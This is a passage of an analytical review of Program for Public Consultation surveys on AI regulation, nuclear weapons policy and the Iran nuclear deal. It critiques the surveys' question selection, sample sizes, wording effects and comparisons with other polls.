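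On other topics the two formats gave different results. The Program for Public Consultation's *The National Common Ground* (2026) compares many of the short questions with earlier simulations. A tax on buying stocks and bonds had 72 percent support in a June 2025 simulation, 16 points more than in the short question. Support for renewing larger health insurance subsidies was higher in the short question, at 81 percent in 2026 compared with 67 percent in a 2024 simulation. Neither gap measures only the effect of a briefing, because the tax simulation offered a choice of two rates and the subsidies had expired by 2026, a fact included in the short question. Still, these cases are a reason not to conclude from the AI results that briefings make no difference.

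The AI surveys can't show how removing the briefing affected support, because too much else changed at the same time. PPC asked the short questions two years after the first simulation, and it surveyed all adults instead of only registered voters. The proposals also became milder. The 2024 versions barred programs that failed their tests and made companies fix any problems that audits found, while the 2026 questions mention no consequences. The treaty questions no longer mention inspections. Milder proposals should attract more support, which could hide a drop caused by removing the briefing.

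A randomized comparison would remove these problems. PPC could randomly assign people in the same week to either the short question or the full simulation, with the same final wording for both groups. Any gap larger than chance would then be the effect of the briefing and arguments. PPC already splits its samples at random, which is how it chose the national respondents who got the AI questions. If it had split the February sample in half, the margin of error on the gap would have been about 3 points before weighting, which is precise enough to detect a 5-point effect most of the time, but not a 2-point one.

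If the totals in the two groups were equal, either nobody had changed their mind or the changes had canceled out. Asking the same people before and after the briefing would show which, as long as another group also answered twice without a briefing, because some people change their answers for no particular reason. A separate group could choose between two statements, such as that the government should require tests or that companies should decide for themselves. If support for testing was much lower in that group, the favor-or-oppose format probably inflated it.

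### How PPC chose the questions

*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the October wrap-up from the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), reports that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally and on 82 in every state and district surveyed. Kull concluded that there is "far more common ground among the American people than there is in Congress". But PPC also explains that it chose the questions because the policies had already won bipartisan support in its earlier simulations. The count therefore doesn't measure how often Republicans and Democrats agree. To measure that, PPC would have to draw proposals from Congress without looking at past results, and include the ones that divide the parties.

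PPC filtered the AI questions in the same way. It dropped two of the nine proposals from 2024: the ban on sharing sexual deepfakes, which had since become law, and the disclosure of training data, which was the least popular of the nine.

The series tested whether earlier agreement would hold up without a briefing and in places where elections are close, and on AI it did. This result is useful to a candidate who wonders whether a national majority for regulation extends to a swing district, but it doesn't support Kull's broader comparison with Congress.

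### Small groups in single districts

A sample of 400 people in one district might include 140 Republicans. The Program for Public Consultation (PPC)'s formula gives them a margin of error of √(1 / 140), or about 8.5 points, before weighting. Weighting increases the margin. PPC surveyed 500 adults in Colorado's 8th district in May and June and reported a margin of 6.0 points, where the unweighted figure would be 4.5. The same proportional increase would give 140 Republicans a margin of about 11 points. Pew Research Center's *Midterm election preferences of the 2026 typology groups* (2026) gives a similar margin, 10.1 points, for a group of 144 voters.

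The lowest Republican result for audits was 59 percent. If it came from a district with 140 Republicans, true support there could be from 48 to 70 percent, so PPC could not be sure of a Republican majority in that district. In 2024 Kull and colleagues allowed for this problem, but too leniently. Their party subgroups had margins of error of about 7 points, and they called a 53–47 result "statistically divided" because the 6-point gap was smaller than the margin. By that rule 54–46 counts as a majority, although true support could be as low as about 47 percent.

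Small samples also explain much of the variation between places. Suppose that 78 percent of Republicans in every place favored pre-testing. In 39 separate samples of 140 Republicans, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 15 points by chance alone, or by about 20 points if the samples were weighted like Colorado's. The actual difference was 22 points. Some samples had many more than 140 Republicans, which would reduce the role of chance, but the ranges are still weak evidence that any particular district differs from the country.

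The 39 results also overlap. The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 500 people in each of Iowa's four districts and combined them into the statewide sample of 2,000, so the state result doesn't independently confirm the district results.

The broader finding is more reliable than any single district figure. If actual support within a party had been close to 50 percent in many places, chance would have pushed some results below half, but on AI none fell below 59 percent.

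### What other pollsters found

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed a probability-based panel at almost the same time as PPC's national survey. In February and March, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much, according to Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In June and July, 68 percent said "too little", a change within the margin of error, according to Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). So PPC's finding that most Americans want more regulation does not depend on its opt-in panels.

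The parties were much further apart in Annenberg's survey, however. In the summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said "too little", a gap of 22 points, while PPC found a gap of only 4 points on pre-testing. The difference probably comes from the question. People who are asked whether the government has done enough are partly judging the Trump administration, and a Republican can favor pre-testing AI programs while thinking that the administration has handled AI well. The comparison is less clear for independents because Annenberg's two publications give different figures for how many said "too little" in the spring, 72 percent in one and 61 percent in the other.

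Americans are also uneasy about AI in general. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39 percent expected it to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 18 percent expected a positive one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse. Neither result shows which rules people want.

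Majorities for AI regulation are smaller in polls that make it easier to stay neutral. In an August 2024 Pew question, which PPC includes in its collection of outside polls, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, 21 percent worried that it would go too far, and the rest were not sure. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58 percent agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI and 17 percent disagreed. Among people who took a side, 73 percent in the first poll and 77 percent in the second favored regulation, which is close to PPC's results. PPC's 78 percent for pre-testing therefore probably includes many people whom another pollster would have recorded as undecided.

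The wording matters even more for questions about autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Gallup found that 48 percent opposed the US military developing such weapons and 39 percent supported it. In contrast, 79 percent of PPC's respondents favored a treaty banning them. Some people evidently want a ban that binds every country but would build the weapons without one. PPC's question did not cover what the United States should do if Russia or China refused to sign.

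### What PPC did not ask

PPC did not ask whether federal rules should override state AI laws, although both of the main bills that Congress drafted in 2026 would do this. In the spring, Annenberg asked who should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. But people who want the federal government to lead may not want it to override existing state laws.

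PPC's series also left out data centers, the AI issue on which opinion changed fastest. Annenberg found that the share of respondents who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and the summer. Most of the same people answered both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise.

The surveys also don't show how much voters care about AI regulation. In February, 73 percent told PPC that it was very or extremely important to know the views of congressional candidates "on these issues", but the phrase covered everything in the survey, from food stamps to foreign aid. A person can favor all seven AI proposals and never consider them when voting. PPC could have measured how much AI matters to voters by asking them to rank it against other issues, or to choose between candidates who differed on AI as well as on taxes or abortion.

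## Surveys on nuclear weapons and Iran

PPC ran policymaking simulations on Iran's nuclear program in 2014 and 2015 and on American nuclear weapons in 2019. These surveys have better samples than the AI surveys because PPC drew respondents from probability-based panels. In the Iran surveys, PPC also asked people to rate each policy before and after reading the arguments, which provides some evidence of how the arguments affected their ratings.

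### American nuclear weapons in 2019

*Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation that PPC and CISSM ran with 2,264 registered voters between January 7 and February 1, 2019. Both experts who supported the Trump administration's nuclear policy and experts who preferred more restraint reviewed the text. To keep respondents from simply following their party, PPC did not tell them who had made each argument.

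The survey covered these policies:

- **Arms control treaties with Russia** limit both countries' nuclear weapons and allow inspections. New START, signed in 2010, capped long-range warheads and was due to expire in 2021 unless both sides extended it for five years.
- **The testing moratorium** is the American practice, since the early 1990s, of not setting off nuclear explosions as tests.
- **A minimum retaliatory force** is one that could survive an all-out surprise attack and answer with a major nuclear strike.
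- **Land-based missiles** are one of three ways the United States can deliver long-range weapons, along with submarines and bombers. About 400 were due for replacement by 2030.
- **Low-yield warheads** are less powerful than most nuclear weapons. The proposal was to put some on submarine missiles.
- **The first-use bill** would make the president get a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first. The president could still answer a nuclear attack alone.

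The table gives the percentage who found the arguments convincing and the percentage who favored each policy:

| Policy | Argument for | Argument against | All | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue arms treaties with Russia | 69 | 45 | 83 | 84 | 83 | 80 or more |
| Extend New START | 84 | 44 | 82 | 77 | 89 | 74 |
| Continue the testing moratorium | – | – | 87 | 85 | 90 | 83 |
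| Keep a minimum retaliatory force | 85 | 50 | 85 | 94 | 79 | 80 |
| Phase out land-based missiles | 70 | 68 | 61 | 53 | 69 | 57 |
| Put low-yield warheads on submarines | 73 and 62 | 58 and 62 | 65 | 77 | 56 | 64 |
| Require a declaration of war for first use | 78 | 53 | 68 | 59 | 74 | 73 |

The 61 percent who favored phasing out land-based missiles include two groups. Thirty-three percent wanted to scrap the missiles and cut the total from 1,550 warheads to 1,150, while 28 percent wanted to scrap them but keep the total at 1,550 by putting more warheads on submarines and bombers. Another 32 percent wanted new missiles and the same total of 1,550. In all, 60 percent chose to keep the total at 1,550, so there was no majority for a smaller arsenal.

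Most respondents wanted Congress to share the decision to use nuclear weapons first, but few wanted to rule out first use. When PPC asked what the United States should announce about its intentions, 57 percent wanted to keep the existing policy of ambiguity, 22 percent wanted a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and 18 percent wanted the government to name the non-nuclear attacks that might provoke a nuclear response.

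### Why people backed a weapon but not the principle behind it

The answers on low-yield warheads seem to conflict. PPC told respondents that Russia was developing warheads about half as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States could already respond with similar ones, but only from bombers that might take hours to arrive. Sixty-five percent favored putting such warheads on submarine missiles, which are faster.

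PPC then asked the same people what nuclear capability the United States needs in general. Forty-nine percent said it was enough to be able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate with a major strike, while 43 percent said the country also needed to be able to respond with only the type of weapon the enemy had used. Because 65 percent had wanted the new warheads, at least 14 percent of respondents wanted them and also said the ability to retaliate with a major strike was enough.

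These people did not necessarily contradict themselves. A person can think the existing force is enough and still accept an addition, especially when the question doesn't mention its cost. There was also a reason to want the warheads unrelated to matching Russia, as 62 percent found it convincing that European allies would otherwise doubt America's commitment. And the general principle goes much further than adding one warhead, because it would require matching every type of weapon an enemy might use.

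Kull nevertheless concluded, in CISSM's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Favor Prohibiting President from Using Nuclear Weapons First* (2019), that the public "opposes ideas for making nuclear threats a more usable instrument of policy". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 65 percent, because the main argument for the warheads was that they would make a threat to retaliate in kind more believable. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to give tactical weapons and limited nuclear strikes a larger role in its guidance. Supporters of that change could cite the 65 percent, and opponents the 49 percent.

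### The same policies in 2026

PPC asked again about three of these policies in the short questions of its battleground series. In October 2026 Kull and colleagues reported that 69 percent of adults nationally would require a declaration of war before the president could answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Seventy-eight percent wanted to continue the testing moratorium, and 79 percent favored arms control treaties with Russia. In the 39 competitive states and districts, at least 57 percent of each party supported each policy.

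Support for the moratorium was 9 points lower than in 2019. It had already fallen to 75 percent nationally in the Program for Public Consultation's *Swing Six* (2024). Respondents to that survey still received briefings, so the switch to short questions can't explain the drop. It may reflect a real change in opinion or the move from registered voters to all adults.

Democrats were more supportive than Republicans on declaring war in 2019, by 74 to 59 percent, but Republicans were more supportive in 2026, by 77 to 64 percent, although a Republican was president both times. In the 2026 survey, Democrats were more supportive, by 82 to 63 percent, of another limit on presidential power, an automatic end to funding for military action after 60 days without Congress's approval. Kull and colleagues do not explain the reversal on declaring war, and they may have swapped the two parties' figures by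 mistake.

Kull said the public opposes any president having "singular control over US military force, especially nuclear weapons". The results don't support "especially", since 69 percent favored the nuclear limit and 71 percent favored the funding limit.

The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, but it expired on February 5, 2026, six days before PPC's national survey began. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, a Russian official said the two sides were not in contact about arms control, according to the Arms Control Association. In November, Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no plans for arms control talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

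The testing moratorium was still in place when PPC asked about it, but Trump had raised the prospect of new tests in a social media post in late October 2025. Members of Congress responded with bills to block or restrict explosive testing, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group.

### Rules and crises

People who favor limits on nuclear weapons in peacetime may feel differently during a war. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in their 2017 paper *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Respondents read a made-up news story in which Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and the United States went to war. The president could continue a ground invasion in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to force Iran to surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad.

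About 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike in the version of the story with 100,000 Iranian civilian deaths, compared with about 48 percent in the version with 2 million. In both versions, roughly six in ten said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

In 2019 Sagan and Valentino published a similar experiment on North Korea with Alida Haworth. Most respondents did not want the United States to launch a preventive strike, but about a third supported one. That share hardly changed when the strike was nuclear or when the expected number of North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million.

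People respond very differently to general questions than to the Mashhad story. YouGov found that only 17 percent of Americans supported a nuclear first strike by the United States, although 62 percent would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack. Respondents to general questions have to imagine the circumstances, whereas in the Mashhad story the enemy had struck first, and respondents had to weigh the deaths of American soldiers against those of foreign civilians.

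PPC's questions about Congress also concern who should decide, which is separate from what the decision should be. Someone could insist that Congress declare war first and still support the strike on Mashhad once it did. The 68 percent support for the first-use bill in 2019 is therefore consistent with the finding that a majority would approve the bombing.

PPC's 2019 survey contains a milder example. After 87 percent endorsed the testing moratorium, PPC asked respondents to imagine an invention that might let the United States destroy more of an enemy's nuclear weapons, but would require breaking the moratorium to test it. Only 56 percent then opposed testing, and Republicans favored a test by 52 to 47 percent. At least 29 percent of respondents supported the moratorium in general but would break it in this case.

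The experiments also have a weakness, because their news stories gave expected death tolls and a clear choice, and experts would dispute both in a real crisis. They are still evidence of what many Americans would accept if they believed the story, which is a reason not to treat the answers about rules as a prediction.

### The Iran simulations

Enriched uranium can fuel power plants or, if enriched much further, nuclear bombs. On July 14, 2015, Iran reached a deal about its nuclear program with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany. Iran agreed to keep enrichment below 3.67 percent for 15 years, far short of the roughly 90 percent usually needed for a weapon. It also agreed to cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium by 98 percent, put two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage and accept inspections. In return, the other countries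 would lift or suspend their nuclear sanctions. Congress had until September 17 to reject the deal, according to *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015).

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) began testing opinion on a deal with Iran in 2014. In its survey *Americans on Negotiations with Iran*, respondents chose between a deal that allowed limited enrichment and new sanctions meant to end enrichment completely. They first rated twelve arguments, three for and three against each option, which PPC had drawn mainly from speeches in Congress. The survey did not include military action as an option because few members of Congress had argued for it at length.

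PPC repeated the exercise in February 2015 and published the results in March, with the university's Anwar Sadat Chair, as *Americans on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (Program for Public Consultation, 2015). It then surveyed a red state, a blue state and a swing state for *Negotiations with Iran* (Kull, Ramsay et al., 2015). The final survey, reported in *Assessing the Iran Deal* (Program for Public Consultation, 2015), was about the finished agreement.

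Percentage in favor of a deal:

| Survey | Sample | All | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, June–July 2014 | 748 adults | 61 | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| National, February 2015 | 710 adults | 61 | 61 | 66 | 54 |
| Oklahoma, February–June 2015 | 479 registered voters | 73 | 62 | 88 | 63 |
| Maryland, February–June 2015 | 475 registered voters | 74 | 60 | 85 | 63 |
| Virginia, February–June 2015 | 513 registered voters | 75 | 62 | 87 | 68 |
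| National, August 2015 | 702 registered voters | 52 | 30 | 69 | 60 |

*After Weighing Options, Majority Approves Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), a press release from the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), reports that 55 percent of respondents ultimately approved the deal. According to the questionnaire, respondents first voted 52 to 47 percent for approval, a lead within the margin of error. PPC then asked only the opponents what they would do instead and let them switch to approval, which 3 percent of the sample did. PPC did not give supporters the same chance to change their minds, so 52 percent is the fairer figure.

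The August survey presented seven criticisms of the deal, each followed by a rebuttal, and three alternatives, each followed by a critique, so the argument favoring the deal always came last. Even so, respondents found the criticism more convincing than the rebuttal in six of the seven pairs. The strongest criticism, which 79 percent found convincing, was that Iran could delay inspections of suspicious sites for up to 24 days. At least three-fifths of the deal's supporters must have found it convincing.

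They may have liked the alternatives less. Only 14 percent of the sample ended up choosing renegotiation, and 79 percent thought Iran was unlikely to return to talks and concede more. Twenty-three percent chose tougher sanctions and 7 percent military threats.

Republican support had halved since the spring. Republicans had probably made up their minds during the summer, when the deal became identified with President Obama and Congress began to fight over it. If so, a briefing may do little once a policy is identified with a party. The criticisms did not cause the drop, because only 24 percent of Republicans rated the deal acceptable before reading any of them, and the figure was the same afterwards. In the three-state survey, between 50 and 53 percent had rated a deal acceptable before reading the criticisms. Learning the terms does not seem to be the reason either, since most respondents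 in the three states had seen the main terms of the draft agreement.

After the arguments, the August sample's average rating of approval rose from 5.1 to 5.3 on the 0-to-10 scale, and its average rating of rejection fell from 5.6 to 5.1. The 2014 survey found a similar shift toward a deal. These shifts are small, and some of the change could come from people answering twice. But the ratings were so close that the shifts might have changed which option came out ahead. Respondents gave both sets of ratings after the briefing, so the ratings can't show the briefing's own effect.

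### Why other polls disagreed

Pew Research Center found far less support than PPC did. In *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015), 33 percent approved of the agreement in mid-July and 21 percent in early September, when 49 percent disapproved and 30 percent had no opinion. Excluding people with no opinion raises approval in September to 30 percent, still well below PPC's 52 percent.

Kull explained the gap by saying that ordinary polls record people's worries about the deal, whereas people who think the issue through prefer it to the alternatives. The ratings give this some support, but they shifted too little to account for most of the gap. The description of the deal probably mattered more. PPC's final question reminded respondents that the agreement limited enrichment, required "intrusive inspections" and lifted sanctions only after Iran had made cuts. It did not remind them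 of the 24-day delay or the limits that would expire.

*Americans Favor Deal with Iran; Willing to Back with Force* (Smeltz and Kafura, 2015) reports that six in ten Americans favored the framework of an agreement in a Chicago Council survey from May and June. The survey did not include PPC's arguments, but its result nearly matches the 61 percent PPC found in February. People seem to have favored the outline of a deal whether or not they read arguments about it, though the Chicago Council asked before the summer's political fight.

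The Chicago Council also found that two-thirds of respondents supported using American troops to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, while PPC found that only 7 percent favored military threats. The Chicago Council's question presented force as the way to prevent an Iranian bomb, while PPC's survey presented it as an alternative to a deal, sanctions and further talks.

Other polls from early 2015 measured distrust of Iran more than views on policy. *What Americans Really Think About Iran's Nukes* (Berman, 2015) reports that 77 percent of respondents to a February Gallup poll said an Iranian nuclear capability would be a critical threat. Clement (2015) noted in the Washington Post that Americans disapproved of Obama's handling of Iran and did not trust Iran to keep a deal. People who fear and distrust Iran may still want inspectors there. In PPC's 2014 survey, 79 percent had an unfavorable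 view of the Iranian government, yet 61 percent wanted a deal.

### Other Iran surveys and the war of 2026

PPC's archive contains two older studies. *Americans on Israel and the Iranian Nuclear Program* (Kull, Telhami and colleagues, 2012) examined American opinion when Israel was considering a strike on Iran. The other is a 2009 poll of Iranians, whose title reports that two-thirds were ready to rule out nuclear weapons in exchange for an end to sanctions. CISSM has since run its own series of polls inside Iran. Those polls show what Iranians told interviewers, so they can't fill gaps in the American surveys.

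The Program for Public Consultation's archive, which runs to August 2026, lists no American survey devoted to Iran after September 2015. Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026, in an operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026). By November the conflict had become what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls a "frozen war" of rival blockades.

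PPC's closest recent evidence comes from a question about ending funding for military action after 60 days. In the national survey, which ended on February 26, two days before the war began, 63 percent of Republicans favored the limit. In the 39 competitive states and districts that PPC surveyed in July and August, Republican support ranged from 41 to 83 percent and was a majority in 31. The small samples make it hard to tell whether the war lowered Republican support. The fifth attempt in Congress to restrain the war had failed that spring, largely along party lines, according to the Council for a Livable World.
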